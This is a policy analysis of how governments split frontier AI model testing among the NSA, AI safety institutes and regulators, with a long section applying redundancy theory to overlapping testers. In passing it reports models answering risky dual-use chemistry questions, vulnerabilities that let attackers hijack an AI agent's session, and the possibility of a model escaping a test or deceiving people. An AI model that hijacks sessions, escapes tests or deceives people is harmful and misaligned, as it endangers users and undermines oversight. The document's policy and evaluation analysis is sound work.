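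The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards, while agencies with security clearances keep the final decision. It also proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners. The Federation admits that an extra assessor would take time and money but thinks this manageable, because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Time may be the harder problem, because a second opinion on each model would have to fit inside the same 30 days. A review of the benchmark itself could take months without delaying anyone.

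The proposal would not require an AI safety institute, but the institute could do part of the job because its newest agreements already support classified testing. If the NSA and the institute tested the same model separately and compared results, each could catch some of the other's errors. Budd asked for something close to this.

### Biology and chemistry

The order covers only hacking. Its public text does not assign any agency to find out whether a new model could help someone make a nerve agent or a dangerous virus. The Biden memorandum did, but Trump's memorandum of 5 June replaced it. The remaining public instruction to do this work is the institute's own 2025 mission, which includes biosecurity and chemical weapons. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* argues that, based on what has leaked, the August framework also seems to leave out many core AI safety concerns.

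The institute's most visible work in this field since the order is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI released on 28 October. Scale developed it under a research agreement with the institute, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, such as asking for a poison recipe. DualChem asks realistic questions, such as how to make a substance, whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts chose the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them, and Scale keeps them private.

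Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best managed about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on a score of 67% is about four points either way, so chance doesn't explain the gap between the best models and the typical one. The safeguards results are more worrying, because the models' assessments of how serious a question's dangers were often differed from the experts', and even when a model recognised that an answer could help someone do harm, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

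These results don't show how much a model would help a real poisoner, because making a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as correct answers to chemistry questions. A high rate of answering is not necessarily a failure either, since a model that refused every ambiguous question would be safer but of little use to chemists. However, the models' refusals did not match the risk of the questions, which gives developers a specific problem to fix.

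DualChem is mixed evidence about the institute. It tests a dangerous ability outside the NSA's new programme, and the institute helped to make it when its other reports had mostly stopped. But Scale supplied much of the labour, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could easily build similar tests in any field the government cared about. Scale sells this kind of work, so he had reason to be optimistic. A critic could still answer that a government department with a few experts and a contract could have commissioned the same questions. Scale and the institute announced their partnership in February 2025, and its first benchmark appeared only 20 months later.

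### How much of the institute's work moved

The table compares the NSA-led programme against the five parts of model testing. It covers only public information, which puts the NSA at a disadvantage in the comparison.

| Part of testing | Programme under the order | US institute since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Up to 30 days if the developer agrees; no participant confirmed on the record | Agreements with five companies |
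| Several dangerous capabilities | Hacking only | Hacking, biology and chemistry |
| Safeguards | Unknown | Yes, as with Kimi K3 and DualChem |
| Comparison across developers | Possible for closed models; open-weight models exempt | Yes, including open-weight models |
| Public findings | None known | Few |

Critics who want governments to use the agencies they already have can fairly claim a considerable success on hacking, the danger that officials worried about most by 2026. When the White House wanted a serious judgment about hacking, it turned to the NSA rather than the institute, which had $10 million a year and, within weeks, no permanent director. The NSA had decades of experience, secret knowledge of attack methods and a very large workforce. If VandeHei's sources are right, it could also slow a release, which the institute never could.

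The dates weaken that case. The White House gave the NSA this job two years and seven months after the first institutes began. By then the agency had spent a year and a half in TRAINS, the institute's taskforce, and its specialists had advised on the o1 test. Developers were used to government testers, and the institutes had shown in public what such a test involved. It is unclear how much of this the NSA needed. It may have learned little from a small civilian office, or had its own tests all along. Even so, the order shows what an established agency could take on in 2026, and it is weak evidence that the NSA would have done the work in 2023.

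Money and staff may also have mattered less than the White House's choice. The same officials who gave the NSA its new role left the institute's budget unchanged and reportedly told it to stop publishing. With a tenth of the spy agencies' money for chips, the institute might have looked like the stronger candidate for everything except encryption and secret methods of attack. The differences between the two agencies therefore partly reflect what one administration chose to do with each.

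Secrecy is the hardest part to weigh. It is plainly right for findings about how to break encryption, and the institutes also withhold dangerous details. But a hospital deciding whether to trust a model, or a researcher trying to improve a test, gets nothing from an evaluation that the NSA keeps secret. Developers may get little more, depending on which reading of the order is right. If the NSA sends them its results promptly, it duplicates much of the institute's hacking work even under the strict definition. If it keeps the results to itself, the two programmes only overlap, and closing the institute would leave developers without a government tester that tells them what to repair.

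## How other countries divided the work

The US government gave part of its institute's work to an older agency more than two years after founding the institute. Other governments divided the work differently from the start. Britain and Australia decided to rely on existing laws and regulators but also created institutes. France and Japan built their institutes from existing bodies, while the European Union put its model testers inside a regulator. If testers under one of the cheaper designs can get the same models and test them equally well, a separate institute is harder to justify.

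### Britain's white paper

In March 2023, seven months before it launched the institute, the British government adopted almost the same policy that Thierer recommended to Congress a year later. DSIT's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) ruled out a new AI regulator. Existing regulators would instead apply five principles to AI in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. Bodies such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Competition and Markets Authority would use existing laws, according to the BBC's *UK rules out new AI regulator*.

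Ministers reasoned that the risk of an AI system depends mostly on its use. A chatbot can do little harm by summarising an article but a lot by giving medical advice, and a health regulator is better placed than a general AI regulator to judge that advice.

However, DSIT also described where this approach would work poorly. Large language models have so many uses that they were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator". Some risks might therefore go unaddressed because no regulator was responsible for them. The department's examples of unlikely but severe risks included AI's effect on biosecurity. This is better evidence of a gap than most later statements, because DSIT had no institute to defend at the time and was arguing for existing regulators.

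To address the gap, the white paper proposed a risk team inside central government, including computer scientists with a deep understanding of AI. The team would look for risks that fell between regulators' remits and suggest who should deal with them. DSIT promised that this and other central functions would "neither replace nor duplicate" the regulators' work. It also asked whether regulators should share a pool of AI experts.

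So the white paper supports a central technical team, but such a team could have tested models without becoming an institute. DSIT set up the risk team, called the Central AI Risk Function, and in November 2023 told the new institute to supply the team with up-to-date information about frontier AI. The two bodies have similar goals, so they overlap by GAO's definition. The institute produces test results, while the risk team compares AI risks across the economy.

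In the institute's founding paper, DSIT also argued that a new body could act as a trusted intermediary. Developers had no clear channel for sharing information with the government, it said, and competition law and trade secrets limited what they could share with one another. As in the American case, this is a stronger argument for a single point of contact than for a team of testers.

DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (February 2024), the government's response to its consultation on the white paper, was blunter about regulators. It said that many could struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models. It gave the example of a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant because the foreign-made model it runs on was trained on biased hiring records. Discrimination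 law would usually hold the accountancy firm responsible, although it is the company least able to examine the model.

An institute without legal powers cannot close the gap in the law shown in this example. It could discover the bias, but the applicant would still have no claim against the model's developer. If existing law cannot reach developers, that is at least as strong a reason to give them new legal duties as it is to found an institute. DSIT accepted this in principle and expected every country to need some binding rules eventually, but it first wanted to understand the risks better, partly through the institute's testing.

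### £100 million and £10 million

The taskforce that became the institute started with £100 million. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to "jumpstart" the AI skills of existing regulators.

The ten-to-one ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference. The taskforce had also worked on AI in public services and on Britain's own AI capabilities, and DSIT kept those tasks when the institute split off. Regulators could also spend their ordinary budgets on AI. But DSIT promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The institute also got priority access to public supercomputers.

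In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee called the regulators' £10 million "clearly insufficient", according to Wired-Gov, a government news service. The committee calculated that an even split among 14 regulators would give each one about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in Britain, the law firm Wiggin reported. The comparison is not very informative, since a regulator does not need a company's income to check its products. Each share would be about £714,000, which might pay half a dozen specialists for a year. That could help a regulator understand the AI products in its own field, but it would not pay for a laboratory that tests frontier models. The committee suggested that a levy on industry could provide more money.

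The regulators needed the help, because before writing the white paper DSIT had found possible gaps in skills at many of them, though not all. Some lacked technical knowledge of AI, and some had trouble understanding how one product could fall under several sets of rules. The regulators and others DSIT consulted disagreed about which skills were missing and how best to acquire them. Few regulators could have started testing general-purpose models in 2023, though this doesn't mean they were bad at their existing jobs.

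In 2023, while the consultation was still open, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells argued that money and practical power were going to the taskforce and bypassing regulators that were already short of resources. This is a different complaint from duplication, and in Britain it is probably the better one. An institute can do entirely new work and still take money that an older body could have used well. But nobody knows whether the regulators would have received the £100 million without the taskforce. Ministers wanted a visible project before the Bletchley summit, and grants to 14 regulators would have been a less attractive announcement.

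More money would not have given regulators early access to models either. Leading companies had promised the taskforce that access, and when the taskforce became the institute, DSIT had to ask them to extend the promise. The Commons committee evidently doubted that all of them had kept their promise. It asked the next government to name any developer that had refused to let the institute test a model before release, and to report the developer's reasons.

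### The institute's British neighbours

The UK institute has never had a legal identity separate from the government, so ministers could merge it with another body without asking Parliament to abolish it. The web page that carries *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), published on 30 November, still describes the institute as part of DSIT, while other official pages place it in the Cabinet Office.

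The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the most obvious candidate for a merger with the institute. It is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, and its staff know how real attackers work. At first the two bodies had fairly separate jobs. The institute evaluated what AI models could do, while the NCSC advised organisations on protecting their AI systems from attack. DSIT planned to base a code of practice on the NCSC's advice.

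The institute's change of name in February 2025 brought it closer to the security agencies. Its original plan had included studying AI's effects on society, which was not a natural subject for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the new name reflected a focus on risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to SC Media UK, he also said the institute would work with the NCSC, the Home Office and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the armed forces. Each of the three already worked on at least one of those risks.

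A better objection than secrecy to moving the hacking tests to the NCSC is that the testers share models, software and methods with colleagues who test for biological risks and try to defeat safeguards. Moving only the hacking team would split that work, and moving everyone would make a cyber agency responsible for testing biological risks. Secrecy is less of a problem than it is for the NSA, because the NCSC regularly publishes advice for businesses and the public. The NCSC also has some relevant experience, having helped to build the institute's hardest hacking test, so it is reasonable to ask why it shouldn't take over the tests.

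In 2026 the boundary became less clear. The AI Security Institute published joint work with the NCSC on how defenders can use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers, a subject already part of the NCSC's traditional job. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that both bodies were working on how the government should respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, but did not name a lead.

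Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network. The NCSC can help the hospital contain the intrusion, and the institute can explain how the agent is likely to behave and whether similar models would do the same. These services complement each other, but if both bodies advise the hospital on how to shut the agent out, they duplicate work even on the strict definition, and conflicting advice during an emergency could do real damage. The government could avoid this by deciding in advance who speaks to the victim.

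The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, poses a different problem because it is a research organisation. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised that the two institutes would cooperate closely. The division of standards work was fairly clear because Britain left standard-setting to the AI Standards Hub, which the Turing Institute leads, as Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024. Britain therefore avoided most of the kind of overlap that exists between NIST's laboratory and the US institute.

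Research is harder to divide. DSIT told the AI institute to focus on research that universities and companies could not or would not do. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because a university may start on the same question a month later. Some overlap is also normal, since scientists often repeat a study to check whether its result is reliable.

The best British example of overlap is the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government launched in November 2024 with £8.2 million from a national security fund. Its partners include the Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast, according to LASR (2024). *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security*, an article on the trade site Telecoms.com, also lists GCHQ, the NCSC, the defence laboratory and the AI institute as contributors, and says the institute "seems to cover a lot of the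 same ground".

Britain's institute and laboratory do overlap. Both study how AI could help Britain's enemies and draw on the same agencies for expertise. But the laboratory opened a year after the institute, so if one is redundant, it is more likely the laboratory. The laboratory also focuses more on research partnerships with universities and industry than on examining each new model before release. The government could probably have paid for the same research through the institute's grants, and it has not clearly explained why it needed another organisation.

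### France and Japan: using bodies they already had

France came closest to what critics of new agencies recommend. Its national institute for AI evaluation and security (INESIA in French) was created in early 2025 and is not a separate legal entity. It brings together four existing state bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement and testing laboratory, and a government team of digital experts that supports regulators. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry coordinate their work.

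With this design, the government did not have to recruit a whole new staff, and specialists in measurement and hacking can work together without leaving their employers. But those specialists still answer to four organisations with other priorities. If a developer offers access to a model for two weeks, someone has to persuade all four to release the right people at once, whereas a separate institute can assign its own staff.

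Japan took a middle course by founding its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, an older public body that works on computer security and skills. The institute has its own name and director but relies on the agency for administration. Its early work was mostly guidance. Araujo and colleagues describe a document that matches Japan's AI guidelines for business with NIST's risk framework, so that a company following one can see what the other requires.

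In 2025, French and Japanese testers took part in a joint exercise, led by Singapore, that tested models' safeguards in ten languages. The models were already public, so nobody needed early access. The testers' main advantage was that they knew the languages. A fluent Japanese speaker can tell whether a chatbot has refused a dangerous request or answered it in slightly vague wording, a difference that an American tester using translation software might miss. This is useful work for a national body, and it does not require a large new agency.

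It is unclear whether France or Japan has obtained unreleased frontier models for its own tests. When Araujo and colleagues wrote about private access before release in October 2024, they singled out the American and British institutes. If that is still true, France and Japan have shown that existing bodies can write guidance and test released models, but they have not matched the pre-release testing that best distinguishes the American and British institutes. In that case, their designs cost little partly because they do less.

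In two other Asian countries, it is hard to tell from a body's name what work it does. Singapore made an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, its national AI safety institute in 2024, but Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether the centre's work had changed to fit the new role. China used an established cybersecurity standards committee, rather than a safety institute, to publish guidance on testing the output of generative AI. The committee told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks such as AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps to make biological weapons, but it required no specific measures against them.

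### Australia: existing regulators and a new institute

Two years after Britain, Australia made almost the same two choices. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government decided to rely on existing laws and regulators and dropped an earlier idea of mandatory rules for high-risk AI. A week earlier, it had announced an AI Safety Institute with about A$30 million in funding.

Officially, regulators enforce the law in their own fields, while the institute monitors and tests new AI systems, shares what it learns with regulators, and advises ministers where the law falls short. If a new model is good at imitating voices, for example, the institute could measure how convincing the imitations are, and the consumer and financial regulators could then act against companies or criminals that misuse them. On paper, there is hardly any duplication, because the institute cannot punish anyone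 and the regulators do not have to learn to test frontier models.

Whether Australia's division of the work succeeds depends on what its institute can test, and by mid-2026 the institute was still building its partnerships. In May, ministers signed a memorandum of understanding between the Australian and British institutes in Canberra. The two institutes will jointly follow developments in frontier AI, including how attackers and defenders could use it, according to ADS Advance's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026). DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026) adds that the British institute shares its methods through an international network and through agreements with individual countries. The agreement could save Australia years of work on methods, but it does not by itself give Australian staff access to unreleased models.

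Australia's decision supports the case for institutes less strongly than it might, because it was not independent of other countries' decisions. The government was committed to existing regulators and still wanted an institute, but it had also signed the Seoul declaration of May 2024, which launched the international network of institutes. A country without an institute has a weaker voice in that network. Ministers may have thought Australia lacked the function an institute performs, or they may have wanted more influence in the network, and the A$30 million is consistent with either motive.

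### The EU AI Office: a tester with legal powers

The European Union created a regulator that also tests models. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, opened in 2024 to help enforce the EU's AI Act, with €46.5 million in setup funding. Araujo and colleagues reported that the office has an AI safety unit and treats evaluating general-purpose models as one of its main activities.

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A company can follow a voluntary code of practice to help show that it complies. A company that doesn't follow the code has to show compliance another way, which is likely to be more burdensome. The Act also lets the Commission demand documents, examine models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is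 higher. These enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026.

The AI Office can use these powers when a developer refuses access. They don't guarantee that it gets access first, because most of the Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market. A developer that launches first in the United States may owe the AI Office little until it launches in Europe. By then, testers in London could have had the model for weeks because the company agreed to share it.

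In the EU, the relevant question is whether regulators duplicate one another's work. Suppose a German bank uses a model from OpenAI to help decide who gets a loan. Under the AI Act, the AI Office supervises OpenAI's general-purpose model and a national authority checks the bank's lending system. A data protection authority can also ask how either company uses customers' personal data. All three may want to know what data went into the model and how OpenAI tested it for bias, so OpenAI could have to answer similar questions three times.

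The Act reduces this problem by making the Commission solely responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, so 27 national authorities do not each have to examine the same model. But Araujo and colleagues point out that developers have to prepare technical documents for both the AI Office and national authorities, so some overlap remains. This overlap is partly intentional, because the authority that checks the bank needs to understand the model without repeating the AI Office's whole assessment.

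The European arrangement is also relevant to the American proposal to give regulators their own testers. The EU gave a regulator the legal power first and still had to build a technical unit to use it. This supports the view that governments need specialised model testers, but weakens the claim that those testers must work in a separate institute without regulatory power.

### Why the countries are hard to compare

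The table compares the five arrangements, using "unclear" where there is no firm public evidence.

| Place | Legal form | Main source of staff | Access to unreleased models | Tests with published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Part of a government department | Researchers hired for the taskforce, later recruits and secondments | Yes, if the developer agrees | Many, including unreleased models |
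| France | Partnership of four existing bodies | The four bodies | Unclear | Joint tests of released models |
| Japan | Unit inside an existing agency | The host agency and secondments | Unclear | Joint tests of released models |
| Australia | Part of a government department | Unclear | Unclear | Too new to judge |
| EU | Part of the European Commission | Commission officials and specialists | Legal powers, mainly once a model is on the EU market | Joint tests of released models |

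Britain has the strongest record, but its institute's separate identity may not be the reason. The institute had far more money than Australia's and started before all the others except the American one. Britain also hosted the summit at which companies accepted government testing, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A unit inside the National Cyber Security Centre, with the same £100 million and the same prime minister asking companies for access, might have done nearly as well.

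Institutes founded later are at a disadvantage in getting access to developers' models. Each additional tester takes up a developer's time and increases the risk of a leak, so a company that already works with the US and UK institutes has little reason to invite those of France, Japan and Australia. France's INESIA could be refused access even if it were run perfectly. But later institutes can copy published methods and read other countries' results, so they may need less money and less access than the first two did.

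Even Britain's access may depend partly on the United States, where most of the leading developers are. When the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in October 2026 that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, the Cabinet Office noted that this followed work with the developers and the US government, but did not explain the US government's role. If American officials now influence which foreign governments see a model early, a country's relations with the White House could matter more than whether its testers work in an institute, an agency or a regulator.

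## Whether overlap between public testers is waste

Developers' reluctance to take on more testers bears on the last premise of the duplication argument, that the work isn't worth doing twice. Even where the NSA and the US institute both measure how well a model can hack, a critic still has to show that the second set of tests isn't worth running. Engineers and political scientists have studied this question for decades, mostly using aircraft, weapons and guards as examples.

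### Landau's case for redundancy

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau published the classic defence of overlapping agencies, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. It opens with Landau on a plane that developed a rudder fault. The pilot made a safe emergency landing by using other parts of the aircraft to compensate. Backup of this kind makes planes safer, but reformers of government often regard it as waste when agencies overlap.

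Landau relied on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that a machine can be more reliable than any of its parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) reproduces passages in which Landau argued that a little extra redundancy greatly increases reliability. If each office fails one time in ten and their failures are unrelated, two will fail together one time in a hundred, and three one time in a thousand.

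Landau also thought that an organisation with the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. Officials who do not yet know the best method should therefore try several separately and compare the results, according to the extracts in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). This approach suits AI testing because its methods are still new. The AI Security Institute likewise argues that the science advances when more parties attempt rigorous evaluations, though the institute has an interest in saying so.

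A rival can also help officials who cannot judge the work themselves. *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) gives the example of the Livermore nuclear laboratory, which the US government founded to compete with Los Alamos. When the navy wanted a small warhead for its Polaris missile, Los Alamos said it was impossible and Livermore promised it in five years. The navy successfully tested the missile in 1962, so politicians could see which laboratory had been right without understanding the physics.

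But this reasoning could defend almost any duplicate office. In the 1950s the US Air Force and Army each developed a medium-range missile, and a general said they were about as alike as a Ford and a Chevrolet. Blanken and Lepore attribute that duplication to the services' wish to expand. Someone defending a second AI tester should therefore be able to name the mistakes it would catch.

### Two testers who each miss 30% of serious flaws

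Suppose two agencies test a model that has a serious flaw, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. The figure is only an illustration. The chance that both miss the flaw is

p² + r × p × (1 − p),

where p is each tester's chance of missing it and r is the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, the misses are independent. If r is 1, the two testers always miss the same flaws.

If two testers each miss a flaw 30% of the time and their misses are independent, both miss it 9% of the time (0.3²). If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 19.5% of the time (0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21). Out of 100 models with such a flaw, the first tester would miss 30. The second would catch 21 of those if the misses were independent, but only ten or eleven if they had a correlation of 0.5.

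Testers make correlated errors because of what they share. If both use the same hacking tasks and none involves factory equipment, neither will learn that the model is good at attacking factories. If the same specialists advise both teams, both may inherit those specialists' assumptions. A developer might also send both agencies an early version that has trouble using software tools, and both would then underestimate the finished model, even if their tests were very different.

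A backup adds little protection if it shares the flaws of the system it backs up. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, when a software fault shut down the guidance computer and its identical backup within milliseconds of each other. Using different designs helps, but experiments show that it adds less safety than full independence would. Separate teams from similar professional backgrounds also tend to arrive at similar designs, so a second group of AI evaluators from the same companies and universities may be less of a check than it appears.

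A larger difference in method should help more. Downer gives the example of navy navigators, who fix a ship's position by satellite and check it against landmarks. For biological risks, one agency could use written questions while another ran trials with people in a laboratory. The US and UK institutes partly did this when they tested jointly, since each ran its own tests. Australia plans to learn from British methods, which will make its results a weaker check on British ones.

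Nobody has published how often the institutes miss flaws or how strongly their misses are correlated. The best evidence that two testers can find different flaws comes from their work on OpenAI's products in 2025. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the US institute found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker remotely control a user's session and impersonate the user. Its demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute, which was testing biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, found more than a dozen other vulnerabilities. OpenAI benefited from both, but the institutes were looking for different things, so this is better evidence for dividing the work between testers than for having them repeat each other's tests.

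Whether a second test is worth paying for depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do. By Blanken and Lepore's rule, a second unit is worthwhile if the extra chance of success, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds its cost. Suppose a second test costs $1 million, which is probably more than the US institute spends on one. If one model in ten has a serious flaw, an independent second tester will catch a flaw that the first one missed in 2.1% of tests. Each catch must be worth about $48 million to justify the spending, or about $95 million if there is a correlation of 0.5 between the two testers. Preventing an attack on a country's hospitals could well be worth that much, but finding another way to make a chatbot produce insults would not be.

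A second tester can also raise false alarms. This is a small problem when testing a model's hacking ability, because a tester can demonstrate a working attack. It is a larger problem when testers judge how much a model would help a poisoner, because two competent teams may disagree and neither can prove the other wrong.

### When a second tester weakens the first

Unlike a second aircraft engine, a second agency may lead the first to make less effort. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models agencies that have their own policy aims and choose how much effort to make, and a political leader who decides how many agencies to give a task. A second agency can help when the agencies' aims differ from the leader's. It helps less if even one agency already wants roughly what the leader wants, and several agencies may then achieve less than one would alone, because each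 can leave the effort to the others.

Suppose Congress wants developers to hear about flaws quickly, while the NSA would rather keep some flaws for its own use. An institute that shares its results with them would be valuable to Congress. But if the institute was already testing hacking well, giving the NSA the same job might tempt the institute's staff to do less, assuming the larger agency had covered it.

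Ting also found that a leader may not need a second agency if the leader can take the job away from the first. This counts against permanent duplication in Britain and the United States, where the government can reassign model testing without new legislation. But the threat of reassignment is credible only if another body can take over, which is a reason to keep a second team able to do the testing.

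*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng 2005) gives a simpler model of the same problem. Each member of a team watches for errors, which takes effort, and all of them suffer if an error gets through. Adding a member always makes the others less careful. The team still becomes more reliable if easing off slightly removes most of the burden of watching, because members then have little reason to ease off further. Otherwise, it can become less reliable.

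In the earlier example, one careful tester misses 30% of serious flaws. Two less careful testers whose misses are independent would together miss more than that only if each missed more than about 55%. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, the threshold would be about 42%. The same thresholds apply if a government creates its second team by splitting the first and both halves become less skilled.

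After the attacks of September 2001, Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) raised similar worries about adding guards at American nuclear sites. Besides shared errors and shirking, Sagan warned of overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel better protected. A developer might, for instance, release a model sooner because two agencies had examined it. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* replied that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. They do not show that extra guards, or extra testers, would bring no benefit.

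### What repeated testing costs

Specialists are probably the scarcest resource. At AI companies, new PhDs often earn twice the usual federal pay cap, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. If two agencies compete for the few specialists who will accept a government salary, the second may build its team partly from people the first would otherwise employ.

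The Federation of American Scientists estimates that evaluating existing models costs millions of dollars a year in computing, depending on the size of the effort. Running a test can cost little compared with building it, as with the UK institute's hardest test network for hacking. Two agencies could save most of the building work by sharing one network, but any unrealistic feature in it would distort both agencies' results.

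Every extra tester also adds a place from which an unreleased model or a list of its flaws could leak. Downer describes an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Extra engines make it less likely that all fail but more likely that one explodes. The chance of losing the aircraft is about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. Extra testers could likewise do net harm if a leak, or a model's escape from a test, would be much worse than a missed flaw.

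Two agencies may also make conflicting requests. The institute might ask a developer to fix a flaw immediately, while the NSA might want to keep it secret until the government has protected its own systems.

There is little evidence about how much of developers' time repeated testing takes. In February 2024 China Daily, relaying a Financial Times report, wrote that AI companies had urged the UK institute to speed up its tests. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that the companies had agreed to government testing before release and that the institute was putting this into practice. The companies' complaint was about the speed of one tester rather than repeated testing. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, addressed repetition more directly when he objected to companies having to jump through hoops in every jurisdiction. But he was talking about several countries, and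 his objection might not apply to two agencies that coordinate within one country. Neither complaint included a figure for staff hours or delayed releases, and no developer appears to have published one.

The nearest measurement comes from Chinese partnerships between government and private contractors. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the contractors' compliance costs rose with bureaucratic redundancy, though not in a straight line. More testers would probably burden AI developers too, but developers can refuse voluntary tests, while the contractors had to follow regulations.

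### Freeman and Rossi on shared authority

The legal scholars Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, think "redundancy" is a misleading word for most overlap between agencies. They distinguish four arrangements, three of which have parallels in AI testing:

- Overlapping functions: two agencies have essentially the same job. The FTC and the Justice Department both enforce competition law, and the NSA and the US institute both test models for hacking.
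- Related assignments: agencies do similar work in separate fields. The Agriculture Department sets safety standards for meat and the FDA for most other food. Similarly, the Energy Department has tested models for nuclear risks and the institute for biological ones.
- Interacting assignments: agencies with different missions have to cooperate on some tasks, as border police do with the managers of public land. TRAINS brings weapons laboratories and cyber agencies together in this way.
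- Required agreement: every agency has to approve before something can happen. This has no parallel here, because none of the testers can veto a release.

Even the first arrangement may not be literal duplication. The Justice Department can bring criminal antitrust cases, for example, while the FTC mostly tries to change companies' future conduct.

Freeman and Rossi see poor coordination as the larger problem, because it can produce repeated work and gaps at the same time. Five federal agencies shared American financial regulation, and critics called it duplicative even though some companies outside banking escaped regulation. Similarly, a model's ability to attack water systems could go untested if the NSA and the institute each assume that the other has tested it.

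Merging agencies does not always solve this. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed the work of more than 40 agencies after 2001, yet disputes over drug trafficking cases continued. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, similarly warn against confusing overlap with a lack of coordination.

A duty to consult is a fairly weak remedy, because the agency in charge can often ignore the advice. Freeman and Rossi describe an exception in endangered species law, where an agency that ignores wildlife experts risks losing in court. The NSA's director faces no comparable risk when deciding whether a model is a covered frontier model.

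### Five remedies compared

The remedies deal with different costs, so the best choice depends on which cost is largest.

| Remedy | Costs it mainly reduces | Main drawback | Needs a separate institute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | Competition for staff, repeated requests, leaks | Loses the second opinion | No |
| Lead agency | Repeated and conflicting requests | Agencies may still run the same tests | No, any trusted body could lead |
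| Written division of labour | Blurred responsibility, repeated tests | May leave one tester per danger | No |
| Shared test facilities | Computing and the work of building tests | Shared blind spots | No |
| Regulators buy tests from one body | Competition for staff, several small testing teams | Everyone depends on one tester | Only a central technical team |

A merger works best if the teams want the same thing. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), a mathematical study of agency design, found that competing missions make an agency's priorities less clear, but that one agency may still do better than two if the tasks need coordination. On this reasoning, hacking and biology testers belong in one agency, but not in the NSA, which might want to exploit the flaws they found.

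A lead agency gives developers one office to deal with, and the US institute has had that role on paper since 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) recommends something similar for private auditors. A federal body, funded by industry fees, would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Developers could then no longer choose their own auditors, though they might still face public testers.

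A written division of labour is easy to draw up, but agencies must trust each other to keep to it. The US Marine Corps has about 20 squadrons of attack aircraft, although the Air Force could in principle do their job. Blanken and Lepore trace this to the Second World War and the Korean War, when Marines felt the other services had failed to support them. An agency that cannot count on receiving the NSA's results has a similar reason to run its own tests. Biden's 30-day rule on sharing results, which has lapsed, would have weakened that reason.

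The Federation of American Scientists proposes a shared national AI laboratory, sponsored by the Commerce Department and run by an outside organisation. It could pay staff more than the civil service does. But even a small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, several times the institute's budget, and recent laboratories of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up. Agencies could share computers and secure buildings but write their own tests, which would limit shared blind spots. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, suggests a similar compromise for Congress, with redundancy in designing programmes but less in carrying them out.

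Buying tests makes the most sense for regulators that need them only occasionally. Blanken and Lepore observe that each of the US armed services runs its own motor pool, because it needs vehicles constantly, but gets satellite images from one central agency. For the FTC or the car-safety regulator, a test of a frontier model is more like a satellite image. The institute, NIST's laboratory or a national laboratory could supply the tests, as long as it had the staff and the developers' permission.

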